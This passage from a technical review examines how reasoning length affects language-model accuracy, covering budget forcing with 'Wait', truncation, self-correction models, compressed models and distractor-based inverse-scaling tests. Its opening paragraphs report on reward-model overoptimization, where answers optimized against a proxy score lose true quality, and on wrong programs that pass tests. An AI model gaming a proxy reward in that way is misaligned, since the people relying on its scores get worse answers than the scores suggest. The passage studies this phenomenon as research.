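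Stroebl and colleagues also show curves of reward, rather than accuracy, that bend downward. A right program earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed the tests lost points, and a task with no passing program scored 0. With a penalty of 4 points, reward was highest with a limit of five tries or fewer for all four models compared. The curves peak because the tasks vary in difficulty. Models solve the easy ones within a few tries, so programs accepted later come mostly from hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. A benchmark that deducts points for wrong answers could therefore produce a falling curve even if the share of right answers never fell.

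*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports a real fall in answer quality from too much optimization against a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers, usually from human judgments. The researchers used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of humans and trained other reward models, called proxies, on its labels. They then optimized answers against a proxy, either by choosing the highest-scoring of n samples or by reinforcement learning. With both methods, the gold-standard score eventually fell as optimization continued. Larger answering models did not avoid this fall, and the gap between their proxy and gold scores was very similar.

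More training data for the check helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeated the best-of-n experiment with up to 8,192 answers per prompt and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. It fitted each proxy's highest gold-standard gain with a + b × √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Under this formula, even a large increase in data raises the peak only a little, because √(log M) grows very slowly.

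### Revising an answer

A reasoning model may not collect candidates and choose among them at the end. It may hold one current answer and keep reconsidering it. The simplest model of this has two states, right and wrong. In each round of revision, a right answer becomes wrong with probability u, and a wrong answer becomes right with probability v. If A is the accuracy before a round, the accuracy after it is

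A × (1 − u) + (1 − A) × v.

Accuracy stops changing when the two flows balance, at v / (u + v). The gap between accuracy and this limit is multiplied by 1 − u − v each round. For example, with invented values of 0.10 for u and 0.15 for v, the limit is 60% and the gap shrinks by a quarter each round.

| Rounds of revision | Start at 87% | Start at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 40% |
| 1 | 80% | 45% |
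| 2 | 75% | 49% |
| 5 | 66% | 55% |
| 10 | 62% | 59% |

The same revision process can lower the accuracy of a model that starts well and raise that of one that starts badly. If revision affects some problems differently from others, it can also make average accuracy rise and then fall. Suppose half the problems start with wrong answers, each with a 50% chance per round of being corrected, and the other half start with right answers, each with a 5% chance per round of becoming wrong. If no answer changes back, average accuracy rises from 50% to a peak of 88% after four rounds, then drops to 80% after ten.

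Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same formula and tested it on eight language models and eight datasets. They re-asked each question for five rounds, showing the model only its previous answer. They estimated the two probabilities from a single round, and the predicted curves closely matched the measured ones. When they artificially changed the initial accuracy, the final accuracy still converged to the same value. When they supplied a perfect check, so that right answers always survived (u = 0), accuracy converged to 100%.

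These were mostly small or older models that answered in separate rounds. Yang and colleagues say their theory does not cover long chains of thought. In a single trace, the model can see all its earlier attempts, so u and v may change as the text grows. The trace may also contain no separate rounds. Accuracy could instead fall because longer reasoning makes the answers more scattered, an idea raised in work on budget forcing.

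### Telling a faulty check from no search

The two-state model fits both a search whose check sometimes rejects right answers and a language model that changes its answer at random, so a falling accuracy curve is not enough to distinguish them. An experimenter who can read the traces can tell them apart by listing every candidate answer in each trace and marking the right ones with an exact checker.

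If the share of traces that have contained a right answer keeps rising while final accuracy falls, the model is still finding right answers but failing to keep them, whereas a flat share means the extra text only spoils answers the model already had. Random guesses would also raise the share, so the experimenter needs to compare how often the model abandons right and wrong candidates. A model that drops 40% of its wrong candidates and 10% of its right ones has an imperfect but working check, while one that drops 10% of each has no effective check, even if its trace contains phrases about verification.

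Replacing the check is a more direct test. Abramson changed only the evaluation function, and the translation researchers changed only the score. In both cases, the harm from a larger search mostly or entirely disappeared. For a reasoning model, an exact checker could report after each candidate whether it is right. Accuracy should then rise with length if a faulty check caused the fall. It should rise much less if the model was only elaborating one line of thought, because the checker would have few other candidates to approve. But the reports might prompt the model to try alternatives, so the experimenter should first apply the checker to finished traces, where it can't influence what the model writes.

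For commercial models with hidden traces, the experimenter can instead compare tasks whose answers are easy for the model to check, such as completing a Latin square, with tasks whose answers are hard to check, such as open-ended forecasting. If faulty checks cause the losses, accuracy should fall with reasoning length mainly on the hard-to-check tasks. A similar fall on the easy-to-check tasks would suggest that the model does not use the check or is not searching.

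## Budget forcing: cutting reasoning short and adding Wait

If a longer trace contains more tries, forcing a model to lengthen or shorten its trace should change its accuracy. Muennighoff and colleagues tested both in January 2025, and other researchers have since used their method on models with 1.5 billion to several hundred billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Accuracy rises steeply up to the length at which a model would have stopped by itself. Beyond that, accuracy has risen slightly, stayed flat or fallen, depending on the model.

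### Training and controlling s1

Muennighoff and colleagues wanted an open model whose accuracy rose with reasoning length, as o1's did, at the lowest possible cost. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had a Google Gemini model write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They discarded badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496. They chose 1,000 of these across 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long traces. They did not require the traces to be right, and an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 answers correct.

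They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, to reproduce these 1,000 traces. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. The resulting model, s1-32B, solved 15 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 8 for the model it started from. This training was entirely by imitation, so it never rewarded the model for a right answer.

Budget forcing makes the model answer when its reasoning reaches a hard cap, and adds "Wait" to keep it reasoning when it is about to stop. In one example, s1 counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After the added "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and found three.

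The researchers compared budget forcing with other ways of varying reasoning length. Besides control, they measured the accuracy curve's average slope, taken over all pairs of points, and its highest value. These are their results on AIME 2024.

| Method | Control | Average slope | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 100% | 15 | 56.7% |
| Token limit stated in the prompt | 40% | −24 | 40.0% |
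| Step limit stated in the prompt | 60% | 3 | 36.7% |
| Request to think briefly or at length | 50% | 25 | 36.7% |
| Redrawing until a run is short enough | 100% | −35 | 40.0% |

The stated limits worked badly because s1 could not count its own tokens and wrote longer steps when the prompt allowed fewer of them. Redrawing controls length perfectly, but it selects runs by their natural length, a bias that budget forcing avoids. Budget forcing's slope of 15 is an average over the whole curve, so it combines the gain from letting the model finish with any gain from making it continue past that point.

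### The gain from adding "Wait"

Without forced continuation, s1 scored 50.0% on AIME 2024. Blocking the closing token twice raised this to 53.3%, and further continuations raised it to 56.7%, at an average of about 7,300 tokens. Accuracy had leveled off by the sixth continuation. Muennighoff and colleagues warn that too many continuations can make the model loop repetitively.

The gain is two problems, 17 solved instead of 15. If only those two answers changed, and each change was as likely to spoil an answer as to correct it, both would be corrections one time in four.

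The same researchers tried other words, adding each one twice. They also tested s1 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Forced continuation | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Twice, with no added word | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| Twice, "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
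| Twice, "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Twice, "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Adding "Wait" gained four questions on GPQA Diamond and none on MATH-500, and adding "Hmm" did the same. "Wait" beat "Hmm" by only one problem, on AIME. The largest effect in the table came from making the model continue without adding a word, which led it to solve 14 fewer problems on MATH-500.

Part of the published gain from budget forcing comes from cutting the model's reasoning short. Some of s1's traces never end, and forcing the model to answer after about 30,000 tokens raised its score from 92.6% to 93.0% on MATH-500 and from 56.6% to 57.6% on GPQA Diamond. That is all of the improvement Muennighoff and colleagues report for budget forcing on MATH-500 and a third of the improvement on GPQA Diamond.

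### How much of the curve comes from truncation

Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, tested capping the reasoning and adding "Wait" separately on AIME 2024. Wu tested the cap on s1, DeepSeek-V3 (a large open-weight model) and two Qwen2.5 models that had no training on long reasoning traces. Wu started each model at a cap it rarely exceeded, then lowered the cap, usually by half each time.

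Accuracy fell for all four models as the cap tightened. Accuracy therefore rose with output length for the two Qwen models, as it did for s1, although neither Qwen model was a reasoning model. Their right answers started to turn wrong once the cap was about 100 tokens below the length they needed. s1's output could be cut much further, and it could still answer correctly with only a third of the original length. Wu attributes this to redundancy, since long traces often reach the right answer early and then go over it again.

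A rising curve under a cap thus shows that working out an answer takes a certain amount of text, and that some problems take more than others. A search would produce such a curve, but so would a calculation that never considers an alternative, such as long division, which also gives the wrong result if stopped halfway.

The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a 38-billion-parameter reasoning model that also accepts images. The model's developers tested it on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with pictures and diagrams. They varied the maximum number of tokens it could generate, and also ran it with no reasoning.

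| Token budget | Accuracy on MMMU |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 68.9% |
| 1,024 | 61.6% |
| About 2,000 | 67.7% |
| About 4,000 | 72.3% |
| About 8,000 | 75.2% |
| About 16,000 | 76.0% |

With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model did worse than when it answered directly. Runs that were still reasoning at the limit had probably given no answer, so short budgets lowered accuracy by cutting them off. Reasoning adds 7 points compared with direct answers, but a plot that began at 1,024 tokens would show a gain of 14.

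The average length also points to truncation. With the full budget, the model used an average of 1,272 tokens per question, so at most 31% of its runs can have been longer than 4,096 tokens. Most runs had ended well before that point, so the last 3.7 points of the curve come from a minority of long runs that the larger budgets allowed to finish.

Truncation can make reasoning look harmful. In *When are likely answers right?* (2026), switching on reasoning in Alibaba's Qwen3 models without raising the token limit lowered scores on three of six datasets, mostly because the traces reached the limit before any answer. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem with two small models tested for comparison, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B. On many questions these models never stopped reasoning, and without a cap their scores were near zero, so the developers forced every model to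 stop reasoning after 32,000 tokens. They note that larger models in the same families stop much more reliably, and suspect that the smallest ones had too little reinforcement learning.

Accuracy still rises substantially in a recent model as reasoning approaches its natural length. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested Qwen-3.8-Flash on a cooperative game in which teams had to take the right actions on a bomb that could change as they worked. Teams succeeded in 20.4% of 216 episodes without reasoning, 30.6% with a cap of 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap. Compared with no reasoning, capped reasoning reduced timeouts from 75 episodes to 41 but increased episodes ending in a wrong action from 97 to 109. The first few thousand tokens helped more teams to act but did not make their actions more accurate. Accuracy improved with the longer traces, which is consistent with 4,096 tokens being too few to finish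 the reasoning. The experiment did not push the model past its natural length, so it does not test forced continuation.

### Continuing past the natural length in larger models

Wu also added "Wait" up to seven times for s1 and twice for four other models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was trained to imitate traces from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. The table gives averages over three runs of the 30 AIME problems, or two for DeepSeek-V3.

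| Model | Before | After one "Wait" | After two | Answers the first "Wait" left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% |

The largest gain, for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was three more right answers in 90. The R1-distilled model changed one answer in 90 after the first "Wait", and its second continuation was identical to the first in 55.6% of cases. Some continuations opened with a phrase such as "Let's re-check this" and then reproduced the earlier solution. Wu tried to prevent this by raising the temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random. Repetition fell, but so did the accuracy of most models, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's falling from 13.3% to zero.

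s1's accuracy rose at the fourth "Wait" and dropped at the fifth because the model kept switching its answer to the same problem. Its score could also stay the same while the set of problems it solved changed. For example, after a second "Wait", s1 solved a problem it had missed after the first, but got wrong another that it had solved. Nobody can tell when to stop without knowing the right answers.

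Muennighoff and colleagues added "Wait" inside the trace, before s1 had given an answer, whereas for the other four models Wu added it to the finished output and sent the whole conversation back. A model may be less likely to change an answer it has already presented as final, so these results may understate the effect of adding "Wait" inside a trace.

### Falling accuracy in small distilled models

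Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, extended the reasoning of small models much further by adding "Wait" repeatedly, up to the models' limit of 32,000 tokens. The three models had 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters and were all trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They were tested on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

In all nine combinations of model and test, accuracy rose at first and then declined. The 1.5-billion-parameter model normally used 385 tokens on a GSM8K problem and was right 82.2% of the time. Its accuracy reached 87.3% at an average of 1,100 tokens and fell to 70.3% at 15,980. The test has about 1,300 problems, so a 17-point fall is far too large to be due to chance.

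In some traces, the model abandons a correct answer it had already found. In one problem, a man buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs that raise its value by 150%, and sells it. The model found the correct profit of $70,000 at its natural reasoning length. It repeatedly expressed doubt about this answer but still gave it after 5,000 tokens. After 12,000 tokens, it answered that the man had lost $10,000.

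Ghosal and colleagues also ran a version in which every trace had to have an exact length, from 256 to 16,384 tokens. The software added "Wait" until the trace reached that length and then closed it, even if the model was in the middle of a calculation. This version therefore combined forced continuation with truncation. In one of their examples, the model was asked to simplify √242 and wrote the right answer, 11√2, early on. At 2,048 tokens the software cut it off during another factorization, just after "242 = 2 *", and it answered 2. Accuracy also fell with length in this version, but some of the errors came from the truncation. A third version set only a minimum length, and accuracy fell there too.

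### A variance model of the rise and the fall

Ghosal and colleagues explain both parts of the curve by a growing spread in the model's answers. In their simplified model, an answer is a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean μₘ and variance σₘ². The reward for an answer follows a bell curve centred on the right value μᵣ, with variance σᵣ². If d is the distance between the two means and V is the total variance σₘ² + σᵣ², the average reward is

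reward = 1/√(2πV) × exp(−d² / 2V).

Adding "Wait" increases σₘ² and leaves everything else unchanged. The exponential factor then grows, because a wider spread of answers reaches the right value more often. The first factor shrinks, because more answers fall far away on all sides. To find where the two effects balance, take the logarithm,

log reward = constant − ½ log V − d² / 2V,

and set its derivative with respect to V to zero:

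−1/(2V) + d²/(2V²) = 0, so V = d².

The reward is highest when the variance of the model's answers plus the variance of the reward curve equals the squared distance between their means. If the reward curve has a standard deviation of 1 and the model's mean answer is 3 away from the right one, the best variance for the answers is 9 − 1 = 8, a standard deviation of about 2.8. A model that always gave its mean answer would get 5% of the peak reward, and one whose answers had a standard deviation of 10 would get 47%. When the distance between the means is smaller than the standard deviation of the reward curve, any added spread in the answers lowers the reward.

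On this account, the early gain is a side effect of randomness, and Ghosal and colleagues call it largely an illusion. But near misses earn no partial credit on mathematics problems, so if "Wait" only added random wrong answers, accuracy on GSM8K could not have risen above 82.2%.

A less literal version of the idea can produce the rise. Suppose a model is certain of the right answer on 80% of problems and gives the right answer 10% of the time on the rest, so its accuracy is 82%. If extra text makes its answers on the uncertain problems more varied, so that it is right 30% of the time, and leaves its other answers unchanged, accuracy rises to 86%. Even more variation would eventually introduce errors on the problems it was certain about, and accuracy would fall.

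This can be tested by tracking each problem's most common answer, because Ghosal and colleagues drew several answers after each "Wait". Under the variance model, that answer stays the same and only the scatter around it grows. If "Wait" led to real corrections, the most common answer would change from wrong to right on some problems.

They used these samples to measure entropy, which is zero when a model always gives the same answer and grows as its answers vary more. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, entropy rose from 0.02 at the natural length to 0.12 at about 5,000 tokens, while accuracy rose by 1.5 points. At about 16,000 tokens, entropy was 3.0 and accuracy was 78.3%, down from 83.2% at the natural length.

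The final accuracy of 78.3% and final entropy of 3.0 are implausible together if entropy measures only differences between final answers. The wrong answers to a typical problem would have to be spread evenly over about 90,000 different values, or about 1,300 if the researchers used base-2 logarithms. The measured entropy therefore probably includes differences in wording, in which case its steep rise overstates how much the answers varied.

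The measurements are some evidence against the idea that the models talked themselves into a single wrong answer per problem, since entropy would then be expected to stay low. Beyond that, the variance model only redescribes the fall in accuracy, because it assumes the growing spread without explaining it. Repeated rechecking with a faulty check would cause the spread, as in the two-state revision model. Adding "Wait" would also cause it, by repeatedly suggesting that a correct answer is wrong.

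### The same tokens spent on a vote

Ghosal and colleagues recommend using the token budget for independent attempts and taking the most common answer. On GSM8K, 16,000 tokens are enough for about 41 attempts of natural length by the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Taking the most common answer raised its accuracy to about 92%, 10.1 points above a single attempt. Extending one trace to 16,000 tokens with "Wait" lowered accuracy to about 70%.

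This result supports their emphasis on variance more directly than the entropy figures do. A vote removes scattered errors but keeps any error that most attempts share. Since the vote eliminated more than half of the model's errors, many of them must have been scattered. The result doesn't show whether the extended trace was bad at finding answers or only at choosing among them, because voting was applied only to the independent attempts. A fairer comparison would also take a vote among the answers the model had reached after each "Wait". Other experiments compare long and parallel attempts without forcing any trace beyond its natural end.

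### Compressed models that lose answers without a prompt

When accuracy falls after a forced continuation, the added word itself may be the cause. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *ThinkBit*, provide curves without this problem. They compressed Qwen3-1.7B by storing most of its weights in about two bits each instead of 16, and compared their full method with a simpler one. They then cut the models' traces at different lengths and forced an answer. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500.

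| Answer forced at | Original model | Compressed, full method | Compressed, simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 74.2% | 42.2% | 33.6% |
| 2,000 | 77.0% | 43.6% | 34.6% |
| 4,000 | 82.4% | 44.4% | 36.6% |
| 8,000 | 86.0% | 43.4% | 31.0% |
| 16,000 | 90.0% | 39.2% | 28.8% |

The original model solved more problems at every step. Both compressed versions peaked at 4,000 tokens and then solved fewer, with drops of 26 and 39 problems out of 500. The experiment never added "Wait", so the models generated all the text before the cut without being made to continue.

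A trace that ends before the cut gives the same answer at every later cut, so the losses must come from traces still running at the cut. Compression makes such traces common. In a separate test with a limit of 32,000 tokens, the original model finished 99.2% of its traces, while the two compressed versions finished 69.6% and 55.4%. But the 14-billion-parameter model of the same family still finished about 97% after Sukthanker and Cameron applied two-bit compression to it.

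*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) describes an endless trace. The researchers compressed the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-distilled model, the same one that Ghosal and colleagues used, to three bits per weight. On one MATH-500 problem, the compressed model reached the correct intermediate result, then repeatedly produced "wait" and "but", starting new lines of reasoning without finishing. Such words were two to four times as likely to be among the 20 most probable next tokens at points where the model was uncertain. Damage that makes a model less certain could therefore cause it to interrupt itself, much as budget forcing does.

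The late fall in accuracy contradicts the prediction for a search that checks its answers perfectly, but a search that checks them poorly could produce it. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the models that show this fall are small or damaged, and the intact Qwen3-1.7B shows no fall up to 16,000 tokens.

Larger models have shown a related weakness on questions where reasoning gives them little way to check their answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested models on 1,000 short factual questions and found that more reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy for most of them. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more false answers as their reasoning traces grew. Gemini's accuracy also rose, presumably because it attempted more questions.

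### What a forced "Wait" can show about search

When a forced "Wait" turns a wrong answer into a right one, that is evidence that the model could have corrected its error but stopped too soon. It doesn't show whether the model would do so unprompted, because in normal use it has to notice the error by itself.

A flat curve is just as hard to interpret. Wu's R1-distilled model often used its extra tokens to copy its previous response, so the number of candidate answers hardly grew. Such a curve is therefore weak evidence of how much the model would gain from more attempts.

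Which answers change is more informative than average accuracy. In one of Wu's experiments, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct kept every right answer after "Wait" and changed a few wrong ones, but never to the right answer. This pattern would appear if the models checked their answers and could detect the wrong ones. But a model is also likely to be less sure of its wrong answers, so it would change them more often even if it checked nothing. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it had only 30 problems and the models started with only a handful of right answers.

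Removing the word from a model's own reasoning is a more direct test. The Skywork developers blocked "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" throughout the trace. Average length fell by 18%, and accuracy on MMMU fell from 76.0% to 74.1%. The model scored 68.9% without reasoning, so it kept about three-quarters of the gain from reasoning. If that gain came mainly from abandoning one candidate for another, blocking the words that usually signal a switch should have lowered accuracy more, unless the model used other words for the same purpose. The developers' figures do not show whether it did, so finding out would require reading the traces.

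Nearly all the reasoning models that were made to keep reasoning in these experiments had learned by imitation, s1 from Gemini's traces and the R1-distilled models from DeepSeek-R1's. Muennighoff and colleagues suggested trying budget forcing on a model trained with reinforcement learning, and Skywork's developers found a reason to expect that such a model might respond differently. Starting from the same model, they trained one copy by reinforcement learning on mathematics and another by imitation of reasoning traces. Both copies wrote in the same reflective style and improved at mathematics, but on MMMU, which covers many other subjects, the reinforcement learning copy rose from 68.1% to 74.5% while the imitation copy fell to 65.4%.

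They also noticed that models which only mimic the style tend to continue predictably after words such as "Wait", while models that reason better continue less predictably. After a forced "Wait", a model that mimics may therefore produce a stock phrase and repeat its last solution, while one trained by reinforcement learning might produce something new.

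## Tasks with distractors: the inverse-scaling experiments

Instead of inserting "Wait" into the trace, an experimenter can add material to the question that a model could reason about at length to no purpose. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built questions of this kind in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* and found several on which accuracy falls as reasoning length grows, a pattern they call inverse scaling. This happens in much stronger models than the small distilled ones that lost accuracy after a forced "Wait", but not in every model. On some tasks, whether accuracy rises or falls with length depends on the method used to vary length.

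### Counting an apple and an orange

The simplest task is to count two objects. One prompt begins "You have an apple and an orange" and adds that you are not sure of their types. A friend offers a riddle, which gives a 61% probability that the fruits are "exactly a Red Delicious apple and a Navel orange". The prompt ends with "Calculate how many fruits you have." The answer to every question in the set is 2.

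The riddle is a distractor. In a second version of the task, Gema and colleagues replaced the mathematical statements with snippets of Python code. In one, the friend runs `math.factorial(3) // math.gcd(8, 12)` and says it is related to the fruits. The code evaluates to 1, so a model that gave its output as the answer would be wrong. Each version has 2,500 questions, 500 for each number of distractors from one to five, and the real question is equally easy in all of them.

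The researchers tested nine models, all from the first half of 2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4; OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3; and the open-weight models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. They varied reasoning length in three ways.

In the controlled setup, the prompt includes a token budget of up to 16,384 and an instruction, in capitals, to use all of it. OpenAI's models ran at low, medium and high effort instead. Each point on the curve is the average accuracy of all runs with the same requested budget, plotted against the tokens they actually used.

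In the natural setup, the researchers prompted models to reason step by step without mentioning a budget. They drew five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and averaged accuracy over all questions at each rank. Every rank therefore covers the same questions, so hard questions cannot be overrepresented at the longer ranks.

The "cautioned" setup states a reasoning budget but tells the model it doesn't have to use all of it. This tests whether a drop in accuracy in the controlled setup comes from the instruction to keep reasoning.

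The Claude and open-weight models also ran with reasoning turned off. Those runs used a different prompt, with instructions to answer directly without thinking. Reasoning could not be turned off in OpenAI's models, so their curves start at low effort.

### Accuracy on the counting questions

With little or no reasoning, every model was nearly perfect on the questions with mathematical distractors. As its reasoning traces grew longer, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% in both the controlled and natural setups. With 500 questions for each number of distractors, this drop is far too large to be due to chance.

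DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell much further, but only in the natural setup. On questions with five distractors, it dropped from about 70% for the shortest reasoning traces to about 30% for the longest. o3's accuracy stayed close to 100% in both setups, declining slightly in the natural one. o3 also wrote shorter traces than the other two models, which Gema and colleagues say may partly explain why its accuracy held steady.

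The next table shows the direction of the accuracy curve as reasoning length grows. The researchers counted a change as a rise or a fall only if it exceeded two percentage points and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

| Model | Mathematics, controlled | Mathematics, natural | Python, controlled | Python, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Falls | Falls | Falls | Noisy |
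| Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| o3-mini and o3 | Near 100% throughout | Near 100% throughout | Rises | Little change |
| o4-mini | Rises | Falls | Rises | Little change |
| Qwen3-32B | Rises, then levels off | Falls | Noisy decline | Slight decline |
| QwQ-32B | Rises, then levels off | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| DeepSeek R1 | Noisy | Falls | Little change | Slight decline |

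R1's results may differ between the two setups partly because of how the researchers averaged its runs. The controlled plot averages all runs with the same requested budget into one point, even if some were short and accurate and others were long and inaccurate. The natural plot separates these runs by length. R1's accuracy could therefore have varied just as much with length in the controlled setup, but the curve wouldn't show it. The researchers also used a copy of R1 compressed to four bits per weight. Stronger compression made small models lose accuracy late in their traces, so the uncompressed R1 might have done better.

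With Python distractors, Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80% as it reasoned longer in the controlled setup, and fell less in the natural one. OpenAI's models improved with more reasoning effort but remained less accurate than Opus 4 even after its decline, so a model whose accuracy rises with reasoning length can still be the less accurate one. Although o3 resisted the mathematical distractors, it was still vulnerable to the Python ones.

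Accuracy also declined without the instruction to use every token. With mathematical distractors, all three Claude models lost accuracy in both the cautioned and natural setups. With Python distractors, Opus 4 lost less accuracy in the cautioned setup than in the controlled one, so the instruction may have made the decline worse.

More distractors made the Claude models write longer reasoning traces and lose more accuracy. Sonnet 3.7's accuracy fell even with one mathematical distractor, while Sonnet 4's and Opus 4's fell only with several. Gema and colleagues later had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the distractors in more natural language to test whether the templates had caused the effect. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 still lost accuracy as their reasoning budgets grew.

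### How a trace leaves the right answer

In one published trace, Opus 4 gets such a question wrong. In the prompt, you have a board game and a video game, with a 13% probability that they are imported and a 61% probability about who gave them to you. A friend thinks it highly unlikely that you have more than 38 games and highly likely that the number is divisible by 2. Opus 4 correctly answered 2 with reasoning switched off, but answered 26 with a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens.

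In the long trace, the model considers the answer 2 near the start. It then treats the exact percentages as possible clues, looks for an even number below 38 that relates to them, and arrives at 26, which is 13 times 2. Later it returns to the plain reading and notes that two games satisfy all the conditions, but then goes back to the percentages and settles on 26. In its answer, it justifies 26 by saying that the word "calculate" suggests using the numbers, not simply counting.

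Gema and colleagues describe the same sequence in other traces, in which the model becomes distracted, considers the simple answer and then returns to the distractors. They base this on reading examples, not on counting how often each step occurs. Zhou, Ling and colleagues also found, in *When More Thinking Hurts*, that longer reasoning is associated with abandoning correct answers.

The trace resembles a search, since the model proposes candidates and compares them with conditions. But 2 and 26 are both even and both below 38, so the conditions don't distinguish them. The model instead chooses the number that uses more of the prompt, which makes 26 similar to the rare high-scoring traps described earlier. A long trace has more chances to reach such a number than a short one, which may stop first.

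Even with reasoning switched off, Opus 4 listed the given facts in its visible answer, picked out the relevant one and checked 2 against the friend's hints. The "no reasoning" condition in this example was therefore a brief analysis, compared with a longer one.

The Claude trace lengths may be less exact than the others. Anthropic did not provide token counts, so the researchers estimated them by running the trace text through OpenAI's o1 tokenizer. They say they had the full traces, but the published extracts begin as ordinary reasoning and later turn into short descriptions of it, such as "I'm methodically exploring possible interpretations", which read more like a summary. If they are summaries, Claude's real traces were longer than the plots suggest.

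### Questions that look like famous paradoxes

Gema and colleagues noticed that the framing of a question seemed to make models misjudge its difficulty. To test this, they wrote 812 trivial questions that imitate well-known puzzles. One describes a room of *n* people with a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. In the real birthday problem, 50.7% is the probability for 23 people, so a model that recognizes the puzzle has a familiar calculation it could apply. Google DeepMind had used a similar question on a recruitment page to screen out applicants who relied on language models.

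Opus 4 and R1 lost accuracy with longer reasoning on these questions in both setups, while o3 stayed fairly stable in the natural setup. The models often began their responses by naming the paradox that the question resembled, then applied the method for solving that paradox.

The researchers also added one, three, five or seven distractors to some of the questions. In the controlled setup, this tended to raise accuracy, most of all for o3. Their explanation is that the extra text made the paradox harder to recognize, so the models focused more on the question actually asked. In the apple and orange question, by contrast, more distractors lowered accuracy.

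This is also hard to reconcile with an ideal search, which irrelevant text should never help. Here the irrelevant text appears to have helped by keeping the model from starting on the wrong method.

### Predicting grades from students' habits

The counting questions are artificial, so Gema and colleagues also used records of real students. Each prompt lists a student's hours of study, sleep, social life, physical activity and extracurricular activities, plus stress level and gender, and asks for the student's grade between 0 and 10. The researchers tested models on 500 students' records, with zero, eight or sixteen other students and their grades included in the prompt as examples.

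Accuracy is measured here by the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual grades, so a lower error means higher accuracy. Without examples, the error grew with reasoning length in the controlled setup for Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and o3-mini, and less consistently for R1. It shrank for Qwen3-32B and was noisy or flat for the other models. In the natural setup, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini showed a clear decline in accuracy.

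To find out why, the researchers correlated the predictions with each of the student's habits. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise together perfectly, 0 means they have no linear relation, and a negative value means one falls as the other rises. The table gives the results for Opus 4 without examples in the prompt.

| Correlation with | Actual grades | Predictions, no reasoning | Predictions, budget 1,024 | Predictions, budget 16,384 |
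|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study hours | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Sleep hours | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Physical activity | −0.36 | −0.38 | −0.56 | −0.52 |
| Actual grade | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The actual grades depend mainly on study hours and hardly at all on sleep. As Opus 4 reasoned longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep. For a student with a grade of 7.3, it predicted 7.2 with no reasoning, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with the largest budget. The student studied for 6.2 hours a day, but in the longer traces Opus 4 focused on the student's nine hours of physical activity and lack of sleep.

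Most of this change comes from turning reasoning on. The correlation with actual grades drops from 0.30 without reasoning to 0.20 with the smallest budget and 0.15 at 2,048 tokens, then barely changes up to 16,384 tokens. The result is therefore better evidence that written analysis can displace a good first guess than that accuracy keeps falling as a trace grows. The flat curves of o3 and o4-mini are also hard to compare with Claude's, because those models had no run without reasoning and so could not show the initial drop.

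Adding examples to the prompt largely solved the problem. With sixteen example students, Opus 4's predictions correlated with actual grades at 0.64 without reasoning and 0.62 with the largest reasoning budget. All models had lower errors, and the curves were flat except for o3-mini's, which still declined. In the traces, the models looked for the example students most like the one in question and started from their grades.

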